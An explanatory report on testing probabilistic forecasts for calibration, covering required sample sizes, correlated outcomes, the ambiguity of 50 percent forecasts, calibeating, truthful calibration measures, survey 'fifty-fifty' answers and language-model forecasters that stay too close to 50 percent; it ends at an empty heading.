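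One proposal is to start by assuming that the forecasts are wrong by more than some tolerance, and to accept them only if the data rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on the forecaster, which seems right for anyone who claims to be calibrated, but it needs many forecasts. If events given a 50 percent probability happen exactly half the time, a test with a 5 percent error rate needs about 860 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the true rate is within five percentage points of 50. For a confidence band covering the whole probability scale, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 forecasts.

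Uncertainty bands for observed frequencies are wider near 50 percent than near 0 or 100 percent, because outcomes vary most when the chances are even. With 100 forecasts, the standard error of the observed frequency is 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50 percent and 2.2 points if it is 5 percent. Neutral forecasts on yes-or-no questions are usually near 50 percent, where a calibration error of a given size is hardest to detect.

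### How many forecasts does it take?

Suppose a forecaster has said 50 percent 780 times. If she is right, the share of events will vary around 50 percent with a standard error of 1.8 points, so a tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm will object if it falls outside 46.5 to 53.5 percent. If the true rate is 55 percent, the share will exceed 53.5 about 80 percent of the time. The general formula, for a stated probability p and a true rate t, is

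n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(t(1 − t))]² / (t − p)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of catching the error (the test's power).

| Stated | True rate | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 19,600 |
| 50% | 55% | 780 |
| 50% | 60% | 195 |
| 33.3% | 40% | 400 |
| 20% | 25% | 530 |

The last row shows the river forecaster who says 20 percent when the true probability is 25 percent. She would need more than 500 such winters to detect the difference. Small departures from the neutral value can be worth reporting, but a forecaster usually can't tell from her record alone whether a particular five-point departure was justified.

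The table also assumes that all the forecasts have the same stated probability and belong to the same group. If she uses ten different probabilities equally often, and her indicator is neutral half the time, only one forecast in 20 is a 50 percent forecast with a neutral indicator. Collecting 780 of those would take 15,600 forecasts. If she tests each of the ten probabilities separately at the 5 percent level, she has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm when all ten are well calibrated.

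Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a test that divides the record further. Two forecasters each placed the probability of an event in one of five ranges, which gave 25 combinations. One forecaster knew the true probability, and she passed if her range contained the observed frequency in every combination that occurred. With 10,000 forecasts she passed in 11 percent of the simulations, and with a million in 85 percent. Some combinations were so rare that chance alone put their frequencies out of range, so even a perfect forecaster can fail a test that makes no allowance for chance.

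A coarse test is better when the record is small. Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 200 events and 200 non-events for a full calibration curve, and consider it defensible to check only the average and the slope in smaller samples. A line fitted to all the forecasts can show that they are generally too far from 50 percent, or too close to it, long before there are enough 50 percent forecasts to judge on their own.

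### Thirty questions worth three

All these numbers assume that the outcomes are independent. If the river forecaster covers 30 neighbouring rivers, one wet winter can flood most of them, and 30 floods tell her little more than one. When every pair of outcomes has correlation r, the average of n outcomes is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 30 rivers and a correlation of 0.3, that is 30/9.7, or about three. Adding rivers hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 780 forecasts to the equivalent of 89.

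Adding winters helps much more than adding rivers. If winters are independent of each other, each one provides about as much information as three independent forecasts. It would then take 63 winters to distinguish a true probability of 60 percent from a stated 50 percent, and about 250 to distinguish 55 percent from 50.

Calibration tests are affected by correlation between forecast errors, not by correlation in the weather itself. If a forecaster makes each forecast after learning the previous outcome, and uses that outcome properly, her errors will be uncorrelated even if wet winters tend to follow one another. This no longer holds when she forecasts many places at once or issues outlooks for overlapping seasons. Strähl and Ziegel consider the assumption of independent cases unrealistic in most forecasting, and the bands from Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan depend on a version of it. Bands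 drawn around thousands of correlated forecasts can be narrow when they should be very wide.

### Three categories on a triangle

To check a forecast's three category probabilities together, researchers plot the forecast as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one category, and the centre represents equal chances. Wilks developed a version called the calibration simplex, which divides the triangle into hexagons and puts a dot in each hexagon that contains forecasts. The more the outcomes differed from the forecasts, the further the dot lies from the centre of its hexagon.

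*Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023) used the simplex to examine corrected forecasts from the European Centre. The dots were shifted well towards the centre of the triangle, which means that the forecasts leaned too far from equal chances. The study divided each side of the triangle into ten steps, making 55 hexagons, compared with ten bins in an ordinary diagram. Even so, a forecast of 38 percent warm, 33.3 middle and 28.7 cold falls in the same central hexagon as equal chances, so a tester has to separate out the true equal-chances forecasts before judging them.

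The dots don't show how much of a shift is due to chance. *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (2020) adds a significance test for each hexagon and colours the dot by the result. It demonstrates this on 21,240 football forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, each giving the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. Few seasonal forecasters have made that many forecasts, and theirs are much more correlated with one another.

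Jupp, Lowe and colleagues (2011), in *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts*, drew a similar diagram for rainfall in northern South America from 1981 to 2005. A line joins each group of forecasts to the average outcome that followed, so a reader can see whether the errors point in a common direction. They then corrected the forecasts with a fitted curve, which raised the forecasts' advantage over the base rate from about 3 percent to about 8 percent on the three-category Brier score. But they fitted and scored the correction on the same 25 rainy seasons, and the many places on their map shared those seasons, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller.

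### Fifty percent of what?

On yes-or-no questions, the share of 50 percent forecasts that come true depends on how the statements are worded. A 50 percent chance that a bill will pass is the same forecast as a 50 percent chance that it will fail. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 percent to ten such statements and three come true. That seems to show she should have said 30 percent, but if she had worded all ten the other way, seven would have come true. By choosing the wording of each statement after the outcome is known, she could produce any score from zero to ten.

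Only forecasts of 50 percent have this problem. If events given 70 percent happen 60 percent of the time, rewording the statements as their opposites produces forecasts of 30 percent that come true 40 percent of the time. The error is still ten points, and it still shows that the forecaster was overconfident. At 50 percent, the reworded forecast falls in the same bin as the original and can cancel it out.

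People who keep score of their own predictions have proposed several remedies, which test different things.

| Remedy | What the 50 percent bin then tests |
|---|---|
| Fix the wording beforehand by a rule | Whether events of the kind the rule picks out happen half the time |
| Choose each wording by coin toss | Only the coin |
| Count both wordings | Nothing, since exactly half always come true |
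| Drop the bin | Nothing, though the other bins still work |
| Say 51 percent for the likelier side | Whether very small leans are right, given some 20,000 forecasts |

Tossing a coin to choose between "it will happen" and "it won't happen" stops the forecaster from picking flattering wordings. But it also gives each statement an even chance of coming true, whatever the event's probability, so she could give 50 percent to events as certain as tomorrow's sunrise and still pass. Dropping the 50 percent bin is more honest, but it removes the neutral forecasts from the test. A 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the score is informative only when compared with that of another forecast for the same questions, such as the base rate.

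The remaining option is to fix the wording by a rule, which should match the error the tester is worried about. If every statement predicts a change from the present state, the bin shows whether the forecaster expects too much change. If the tester wants to know whether she says 50 percent when she should have stayed at the base rate, each statement should name the outcome with the lower base rate. Suppose she has no useful information about 20 unrelated events, each with a base rate of 20 percent, and gives them all 50 percent. If every statement says the event will happen, about four will come true, and a standard test has an 80 percent chance of exposing the mistake. If she instead chooses each wording by coin toss, about ten will come true, and her forecasts will look well calibrated.

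## Can a forecaster be calibrated and say nothing?

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every odd day and stays dry every even day. The first says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days. The second says 50 percent every day, and it rains on half the days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score distinguishes them, with 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

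### Bins and labels

Foster and Hart split forecasting into two jobs. A forecaster sorts days into bins, one for each probability she uses, and she labels each bin with that probability. Take a bin with the label c, in which it rained on a share r of the days. The formula for the cost of leaving out a lean applies here too, with r in place of the true probability and c in place of the reported one:

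average penalty in the bin = r(1 − r) + (r − c)².

Averaging over all the bins, weighted by their number of days, gives

Brier score = refinement + calibration.

The refinement term measures how mixed the days in each bin are, and the calibration term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Lower is better for both. If the event happens on every odd day and no even day, a forecaster who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days has a refinement term of 0, because she sorted the days perfectly. Her probabilities are 25 points off, so her calibration term is 0.0625. Although she is miscalibrated, her Brier score is a quarter of that of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50 percent.

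Refinement is closely related to resolution, which is how far the outcome frequencies differ between bins. If b is the base rate, the total variance of the outcomes is b(1 − b), and it divides into the variance within bins (refinement) and the variance between them (resolution). So

Brier score = b(1 − b) − resolution + calibration.

Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores b(1 − b). A forecaster therefore beats that score only if her resolution is larger than her calibration term. The table applies this to the ten invented days from the start of the report, when it rained on one of the first five and three of the last five.

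| Forecasting habit | Refinement | Resolution | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sky well (20%, then 60%) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Base rate every day (40%) | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent every day | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Reads the sky backwards (60%, then 20%) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The forecaster who reads the sky backwards has sorted the days as well as the one who reads it correctly. She has the worst score of the four, but anyone who noticed her mistake could swap her two labels and get the best score. Relabelling can't improve the base-rate forecaster's score, because she gives every day the same forecast.

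### As sharp as possible

Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed in 2007 that forecasters should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. The split of the Brier score supports this for yes-or-no events. If a forecaster is calibrated, each label equals the frequency of the event in its bin, so the variance of her forecasts equals her resolution. The sharpest of several calibrated forecasters of the same events therefore has the best Brier score. Sharpness has no value on its own, since the backwards forecaster is as sharp as the good one.

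The maxim is harder to justify when the forecast is a whole distribution, such as a bell curve for tomorrow's temperature. The usual check for calibration is whether a tenth of the outcomes fall below the forecasts' 10th percentiles, half below their medians, and so on. Gneiting and his colleagues conjectured that forecasters who pass this check can't, on average, issue narrower distributions than someone who knows the true ones. Pal (2009) proved this in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, using variance to measure width. He left open whether some form of calibration would ensure that only the true distributions reach this limit.

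A forecaster can pass the usual percentile check without ever saying which days will be unsettled. Suppose the temperature averages 10°C every day, but has a standard deviation of 1 degree on quiet days and 3 degrees on unsettled days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A forecaster who issues the same equal blend of the two distributions every day passes the check. Her forecasts have a variance of 5, the average of the true variances, 1 and 9, so by Pal's measure she is as sharp as a perfect forecaster.

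The maxim also works only if the tester can tell who is calibrated. With a short record, many overconfident forecasters will pass a calibration test, and choosing the sharpest of them would favour the most overconfident.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

The forecaster who always says 50 percent in the alternating climate has the right base rate. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who doesn't know the base rate can be almost certain of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather, by choosing her forecasts partly at random.

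In *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, Foster and Vohra (2011) outline a proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather and tries to make the forecaster look miscalibrated. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Suppose first that the opponent must announce his method in advance, including any randomization. She can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest probability she is allowed to use. Over enough days, the frequency of rain on the days she gives each probability will be within about 1/k of that probability.

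The second step uses the minimax theorem of game theory. If she can keep her loss below a certain amount whatever method the opponent announces, she also has a randomised method that keeps it below the same amount when he announces nothing. That method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so she can follow it without knowing any meteorology.

The forecaster has to randomise her forecasts. If the opponent could predict them, he would make it rain whenever she said less than 50 percent and keep it dry whenever she said 50 percent or more. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

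A tester can make calibration harder to achieve by checking some days separately. Suppose the weather alternates between two rainy days and two dry days, and a forecaster always says 50 percent. She passes on all days together, on odd days and on even days, but she fails on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster who randomises can eventually pass every check on a list fixed in advance, even if the list is infinite and includes every rule a computer program could use to choose days based on past outcomes.

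The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result. If a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows only the test can pass it just as reliably. A fixed pass mark on the Brier score therefore can't separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities scores 0.25, so the pass mark would have to allow 0.25, which anyone can score by always saying 50%. The score has to be used instead to compare forecasters on the same events.

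These theorems show that calibration alone is poor evidence of expertise, though they don't mean that most calibrated forecasters are frauds. The randomising method can also take a very long time to become calibrated. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives the original guarantee, under which the total calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than T to the power of two thirds. The limit on the average error therefore shrinks with the cube root of T, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many forecasts.

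### Beating a forecaster with her own forecasts

Foster and Hart propose testing experts by the Brier score, and they show that anyone can remove its calibration part. They call this "calibeating". Each time the expert announces a probability, the calibeater replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert announced the same number. If it rained on 40 percent of the days when the expert said 70 percent, the calibeater says 40 percent. In the long run, the calibeater's Brier score is lower than the expert's by at least the expert's calibration term, whatever the weather and the forecasts.

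If the ten invented days repeated indefinitely, the calibeater would lower the backwards forecaster's score from 0.36 to 0.20. He would score 0.24, the same as the base rate, with the forecasts of the woman who always says 50 percent, because he can't use them to tell one day from another. He can learn from past outcomes what probability should replace each forecast, but he needs some information about the days to sort them.

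The calibeater's own forecasts may be miscalibrated, so a second calibeater could beat them. Foster and Hart give a randomised version of the method that is also calibrated, and they extend the method to beat several experts at once.

### When honesty looks worse

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them will be calibrated in the long run, but over a limited record she can often look better calibrated by reporting something else. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises her expected penalty by reporting them. They found that the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful.

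In their example, days come in groups of three. Rain on the first day depends on a fair coin, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50, 0 and 100 percent for these days. After 300 days she has made 100 forecasts of 50 percent, and the frequency of rain on those days will typically differ from 50 percent by about four percentage points through chance.

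A strategic forecaster also says 50 percent on the first day. If it rains, she says 50 again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If it doesn't, she says 50 on the third day, which she knows will be wet. Each group then contains one wet day and one dry day with a forecast of 50 percent, so her calibration is perfect, but only because she claimed not to know something she knew for certain. Her Brier score is 0.167, compared with 0.083 for the honest forecaster.

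Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is to pick about half the forecasts at random, calculate the calibration error on those, and average over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster can no longer be sure that a false forecast will offset an earlier miss, because the tester may count one and not the other. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest penalty that any strategy could achieve.

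The problem also arises when a forecaster submits all her forecasts before she learns any results, a case Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If she reports them exactly, no two forecasts are the same, so every bin contains a single event. Each observed frequency is then 0 or 100 percent, and the standard measure, the average gap between forecast and frequency, is at least 33 percentage points. If she says 50 percent every time, the gap is only sampling error. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that under all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never worsens the forecaster's score, whatever the outcomes.

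They then construct a measure that removes this reward. A random cut-off divides the forecasts into a low group and a high group. Within each group, the tester adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. He adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all possible cut-offs. If the outcomes are independent, the expected result is

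miscalibration against the true probabilities + p(1 − p) summed over the forecasts and divided by T²,

where p is the true probability of each event and T is the number of forecasts. The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, so she can't do better than the truth.

But she can do equally well by being vague. If the true chances on the ten invented days were 20 and 60 percent, an honest forecaster and one who said 40 percent every day would both have an expected penalty of 0.02. Hartline and colleagues show that honesty has a strict advantage if the cases are a random sample, but the penalties of all calibrated forecasters shrink towards zero as the sample grows. On the Brier score, the honest forecaster can expect 0.20 and the vague one 0.24, and that difference doesn't shrink.

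In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that no calibration measure for forecasts made one at a time can be perfectly truthful if, over long records, its penalty shrinks to zero for calibrated forecasters but not for miscalibrated ones. Suppose rain on each of ten days depends on a fair coin, and the next ten days are certain to be wet. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten are all dry. If that happens and the forecaster honestly reports 100 percent on the wet days, her record has ten forecasts of 50 percent and no rain on any of those days. If she keeps saying 50 percent instead, she finishes with 20 such forecasts and rain on half of those days. Any measure that rewards calibration and ignores the order of the days would therefore give her a better score for the dishonest forecasts. A longer argument covers measures that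 take account of the order.

The temptation to misreport is tiny because it depends on such a rare run of outcomes. Gokul and colleagues can nearly eliminate it by ignoring errors small enough to be sampling noise and then adding a small multiple of the Brier score, a proper score, to the calibration measure.

Measures designed around the people who use forecasts can have the same fault. Kleinberg and colleagues propose scoring a forecaster by the most any user could lose by trusting her instead of acting on the base rate. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that this rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao also proved that a measure with this kind of guarantee can't be close to truthful in every case if it gives small penalties for saying 50 percent about fair coins. The conflict largely disappears if the true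 probabilities contain a little random noise, and Qiao and Zhao offer a measure that works under that assumption.

### Vague on purpose

The strategic forecasters discussed so far wanted only to look calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and has to pass a calibration test, but also wants to influence what her audience does. In the paper's example, each day has an 80 percent chance of the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and a 20 percent chance after a dry one.

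She could instead say only 60 or 40. After a wet day she says 60 two thirds of the time and 40 otherwise, and after a dry day she does the reverse. When she says 60 percent, the chance of rain is

(2/3 × 80) + (1/3 × 20) = 60 percent,

so she is calibrated. The table gives the long-run scores of four strategies.

| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score | Passes the calibration test? |
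|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or 20, honest | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 60 or 40, mixed as above | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Always 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 100 after a wet day, 0 after a dry one | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | No |

The forecaster who exaggerates her probabilities to 100% and 0% fails the calibration test, but she has a better Brier score than the vague forecaster who passes it. A tester who looked only at calibration would reject the more informative forecaster.

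Jain and Perchet prove that, when the weather follows a stable random pattern, an informed forecaster can pass a calibration test with any set of forecasts she could make by blending her honest ones, and with no others. Blending forecasts of 80% and 20% can produce 40%, 50% or 60%, but never 90%. A forecaster can therefore understate what she knows as much as she likes and still pass, but the test limits how much she can overstate it.

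They also show why a forecaster might profit from being vague. In their example, a financial app forecasts whether the market will be in a good state, which has a 95 percent chance of lasting to the next day. Precise forecasts improve the app's reputation, but users who get vague ones spend more time on it looking for further information. The most profitable strategy is to publish calibrated forecasts that are less precise than the company's own estimates. The model assumes that users know nothing else and trust any forecaster who passes the test. Real users may have a rival app, which would make vagueness less profitable.

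Calibration still gives users some protection. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, people who act on calibrated forecasts do about as well in the long run as they would by acting on the base rate, or better. So a calibrated forecaster can withhold information from the town council without causing it to make worse decisions than it would using the flood records.

### Catching the forecaster who hides what she knows

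So a forecaster can be calibrated and say nothing, either because she has no information or because she is withholding it. If she gives the base rate whenever her indicators are neutral, a calibration test can't distinguish these cases. Comparing her Brier score with that of the base rate shows whether her forecasts add useful information. In the weather example, always saying 50 percent only matches the base rate's score, while saying 60 or 40 improves on it by 0.01 and reporting what she actually believes improves on it by 0.09.

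The score has to be strictly proper, as the Brier score is. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) examines a family of weather scores that give all constant forecasts the same expected score. Some are proper but not strictly proper, so a forecast that differs from the forecaster's belief can have an equally good expected score. The simplest such score for floods would depend only on whether the forecast is above the base rate. With a base rate of 20 percent, a forecaster who believed the chance of a flood was 90 percent could say 21 percent without lowering her expected score.

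Even a strictly proper score does little to discourage forecasters from hiding a slight lean toward one outcome, because the expected penalty is so small. A forecaster who fears ridicule for a wrong call, or whose employer prefers cautious forecasts, may gladly accept that penalty.

The comparison with the base rate also doesn't show how much a forecaster has held back. A forecaster who gains 0.01 by saying 60 or 40 may be hiding what she knows, or she may know only a little. A tester who has the same indicator can find out more by checking the forecasts separately for each reading. If he sorts her 60 percent forecasts by the previous day's weather, he will find that it rained on 80 percent of those that followed a wet day and 20 percent of those that followed a dry one. That shows the indicator contained more information than her forecasts did, though not whether she knew it.

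## Can a reader tell "evenly balanced" from "I do not know"?

A tester who has the forecaster's indicator can work out how much information it could have given her readers. But the readers usually see only her number, and the same number can come from very different states of knowledge. Suppose she gives each of two rivers a 50 percent chance of flooding this winter. The first has flooded in 50 of the past 100 winters. The second has no records, so she treats every possible flood rate as equally likely. If both rivers flood this winter, her forecast for the next winter rises to 50.5 percent for the first river and 67 percent for the second.

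A council that has to buy sandbags today should treat the two forecasts alike. If it can wait, or pay someone to survey old flood marks, new information is worth much more on the second river, but the council can't tell from "50 percent" alone which river it has.

### Fifty as a figure of speech

Many people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. In the 1990s this began to distort surveys about the probability of unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, because surprisingly many respondents answered 50 percent. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess of 50 percent answers to surveys that made people come up with their own number. The excess vanished when respondents saw a scale with explicit options.

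People who gave those answers didn't necessarily believe the probability was near 50. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) studied how to redistribute the excess 50s. When they compared answers given with and without a printed scale, it seemed that the answers of people who had meant "no idea" could end up anywhere from 0 to 100.

A follow-up question can identify some of the people who say 50 percent because they don't know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether the answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. People who had said 50 percent were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Answers from people who said they didn't know were more weakly correlated with their age, illnesses and visits to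 specialists, so they contained less information about actual risk.

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports a later, much larger experiment by the same two researchers. They asked 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions about death, flu and other health risks, and randomly assigned them to type a number, click on a line from 0 to 100 percent, or click on a similar line that then magnified the area around the click. The plain line reduced the share of 50 percent answers by 10 percentage points, and the magnifying line reduced it by 12.

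Part of that reduction is an artefact, because the lines recorded two decimal places and a click at 50.13 no longer counted as 50. When answers were rounded to whole numbers, the reductions were 4 and 5 points. Even these may partly reflect people who aimed for the middle and hit 49. But the answers on the lines predicted health and behaviour at least as well as typed ones, so the lines didn't simply add noise. The lines helped people with weak number skills most.

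Economists have found that rounding can explain many answers of 50. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, used a survey of older Americans who had answered the same four questions up to seven times over 12 years. Someone who rounds to the nearest 50 will also give answers of 0 and 100, so the number of those answers helps to show how many 50s are due to rounding. Rounding could explain almost all the 50s for questions about receiving an inheritance, leaving a bequest and working past 62, but not for a question about future health problems that would limit work, which had far too many 50s relative to 0s and 100s.

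People also round more in the middle of the scale. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that about half the respondents in the same survey gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than near the centre, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. A person who distinguishes 2 percent from 5 may still use 50 for anything from 40 to 60, which is imprecise but still gives the reader a rough estimate.

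Gouret (2017), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a way to identify uninformative answers without asking people to explain them. Americans were asked what a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund might be worth a year later. They first gave the lowest and highest possible values, then the chance that the investment would exceed certain amounts. Someone who says that the lowest possible value is $600 should be certain that the investment will exceed $500. If they give that only a 50 percent chance, their answers contradict each other. Gouret treats a large enough contradiction as a sign that the probability is uninformative.

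By this test, at least 65 percent of the 50s were uninformative. But 50s made up at most 70 percent of the uninformative answers Gouret identified, so people also express ignorance with other numbers. A researcher who deleted every 50 would lose some real estimates and keep many uninformative answers.

The two economic studies disagree less than they seem to. People know something about their own plans for a bequest, and most know very little about next year's stock market. It would make sense for them to round their answers about bequests and say "fifty-fifty" about the stock market.

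### Do language models crowd towards 50?

Language models that forecast events can also stay too close to 50 percent, though perhaps for a different reason. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several model agents search the news and forecast independently. The paper reports that the models often gave 60 percent when something like 85 was justified, or stopped at 95 percent on a certainty to allow for the unexpected. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback made the models cautious.

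They corrected this by stretching the forecasts away from 50 percent, a method known as Platt scaling. In the version they used, it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number:

log(new odds) = √3 × log(old odds).

Multiplying a forecast's log-odds by √3 (about 1.73) moves 60 percent to 67 and 85 percent to 95. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test for forecasting systems, stretching the average of ten forecasts this way lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Human superforecasters' median forecasts improved most with almost the same multiplier, 1.72. So machines weren't the only cautious forecasters, and combining several forecasts may have caused some of the caution.

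The result doesn't hold for every model. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on questions published from May to July 2026, and the Brier score got 1.7 percent worse. Stretching helps only if the original forecasts are too close to 50 percent, so a new model may not need it.

Hedging of this kind also differs from the "fifty-fifty" answers in household surveys. A forecast of 60% that should be 85% understates the model's information, and stretching it away from 50% can recover some of that information. Stretching doesn't change a forecast of 50%, so it can't improve one that reflects a lack of information.

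A poor score is also weak evidence that forecasts are crowding around 50 percent. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 questions, 25 on each of six topics, without giving them news. OpenAI's GPT-5 had Brier scores between 0.24 and 0.28 on four of the topics, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent. But a model that makes bold forecasts and is often wrong can get the same score.

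An older model, GPT-4.1, answered 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40, which is too high if its probabilities agreed with its yes-or-no answers. In that case, each correct answer would have a squared error of at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average couldn't exceed 0.34. The models had to give an answer and a "confidence" from 0 to 1. In the examples Karkar and Chopra quote, one "no" comes with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85. The first looks like a probability of "yes" and the second like confidence in "no". A scorer who treats both as probabilities of "yes" will get misleading results.

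Gouret's method of comparing related answers works better than guessing what one number means. Yuan and colleagues did something similar by asking GPT-5.1 about each event and its opposite separately. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but the average squared error was 0.047, equivalent to missing by about 22 points. The errors were larger for sets of three or more competing outcomes. A model that drifts towards 50 percent on each of four outcomes would produce such errors, because its total would be far above 100. But a squared error doesn't show whether the totals were too high or too low.

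Yuan and colleagues then trained a second model to revise related forecasts together. It improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent when it could read the reasoning behind the forecasts, but by only 2.7 percent when it couldn't. The reasoning evidently contained information missing from the probabilities.

### Equal chances, normal weather

Readers of seasonal outlooks may mistake the label "equal chances" for a forecast of normal weather or wrongly conclude that it means nothing.

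Readers mistake "equal chances" for a forecast of near-normal conditions often enough that forecasters correct it unprompted. In the autumn of 2020, the official outlook gave Southeast Alaska equal chances for both temperature and precipitation. The climatologist Rick Thoman explained to the region's public radio that this "doesn't mean near-normal is likely" (KRBD, 2020). Near normal was only as likely as above or below normal, so a water manager who planned for a normal season because of the label would be ignoring a two-thirds chance of one of the other outcomes.

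In the same interview, Thoman said that a cold Pacific raised the chance of heavy snow south of Juneau. That is consistent with the map, which covers average temperature and total precipitation over three months, because one or two cold spells can bring a lot of snow without changing either very much. But a reader who took "equal chances" to mean that forecasters knew nothing about the coming winter would have missed the warning.

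Deseret News (2025) took the label this second way when most of Utah had equal chances of a wet, middling or dry winter, describing it as essentially a scientific way of saying that nobody knows what to expect. This is closer to the truth, since the forecasters had no clear signal, but they were still making a claim about the odds. A reservoir manager who accepts that claim can plan with the historical range of winters, and should allow for a one-in-three chance that the winter falls in the driest third.

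Conflicting evidence may confuse readers even more than missing evidence. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a focus group that looked at a table of uncertainties in a risk assessment, with plus and minus signs showing which way each one could push the result. The whole group found the table confusing and thought the signs cancelled out. Errors that could go either way make a result less certain, so a reader who cancels them mistakes a poorly known quantity for a well-balanced one.

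### Adding a confidence level

A forecaster could show the difference by reporting something besides a single probability. For example, she may know that one coin is fair and know nothing about the bias of another. Here are three ways she could report the chance of heads for each coin.

| What she reports | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| A probability and a confidence level | 50%, high confidence | 50%, low confidence |
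| A range where the evidence is poor | 50% | 0–100%, or a narrower range |
| No number where the evidence is poor | 50% | No forecast |

US intelligence agencies use the first approach. Under their analytic standards, analysts rate the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement on separate scales, and should not combine the two in one sentence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has two scales, and bases confidence on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. In its guidance for the 2007 report, the IPCC told contributors not to use the middle of the likelihood scale to express a lack of knowledge, as some respondents to household surveys do.

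Reporting probability and confidence on separate scales works only if everyone agrees on what confidence means. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* describes a survey that asked experts how confident they were in scientists' ability to predict a flame retardant's harm from studies of human populations. One expert answered "very low" because, as far as they knew, no such studies existed. Someone else could give the same answer after reading twenty bad studies, or good ones with conflicting results.

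Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three things that analysts may mean by confidence. Analysts may mean that their sources are reliable, that reasonable people would give similar probabilities, or that new information is unlikely to change the forecast much. The third meaning is the most useful for a council deciding whether to wait. It is also the easiest to check, because a tester can see whether low-confidence forecasts later changed more than high-confidence ones.

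A confidence level weakens accountability if nobody checks it against outcomes. A forecaster who says "80 percent, low confidence" can take credit if the event happens and point to the low confidence if it doesn't. The Brier score is calculated only from the probability and the outcome, so she should still be scored on the 80 percent. *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that analysts need to state their confidence explicitly and compare it with what happens, because otherwise nobody can tell how well they judge the limits of their own knowledge.

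### A range instead of a number

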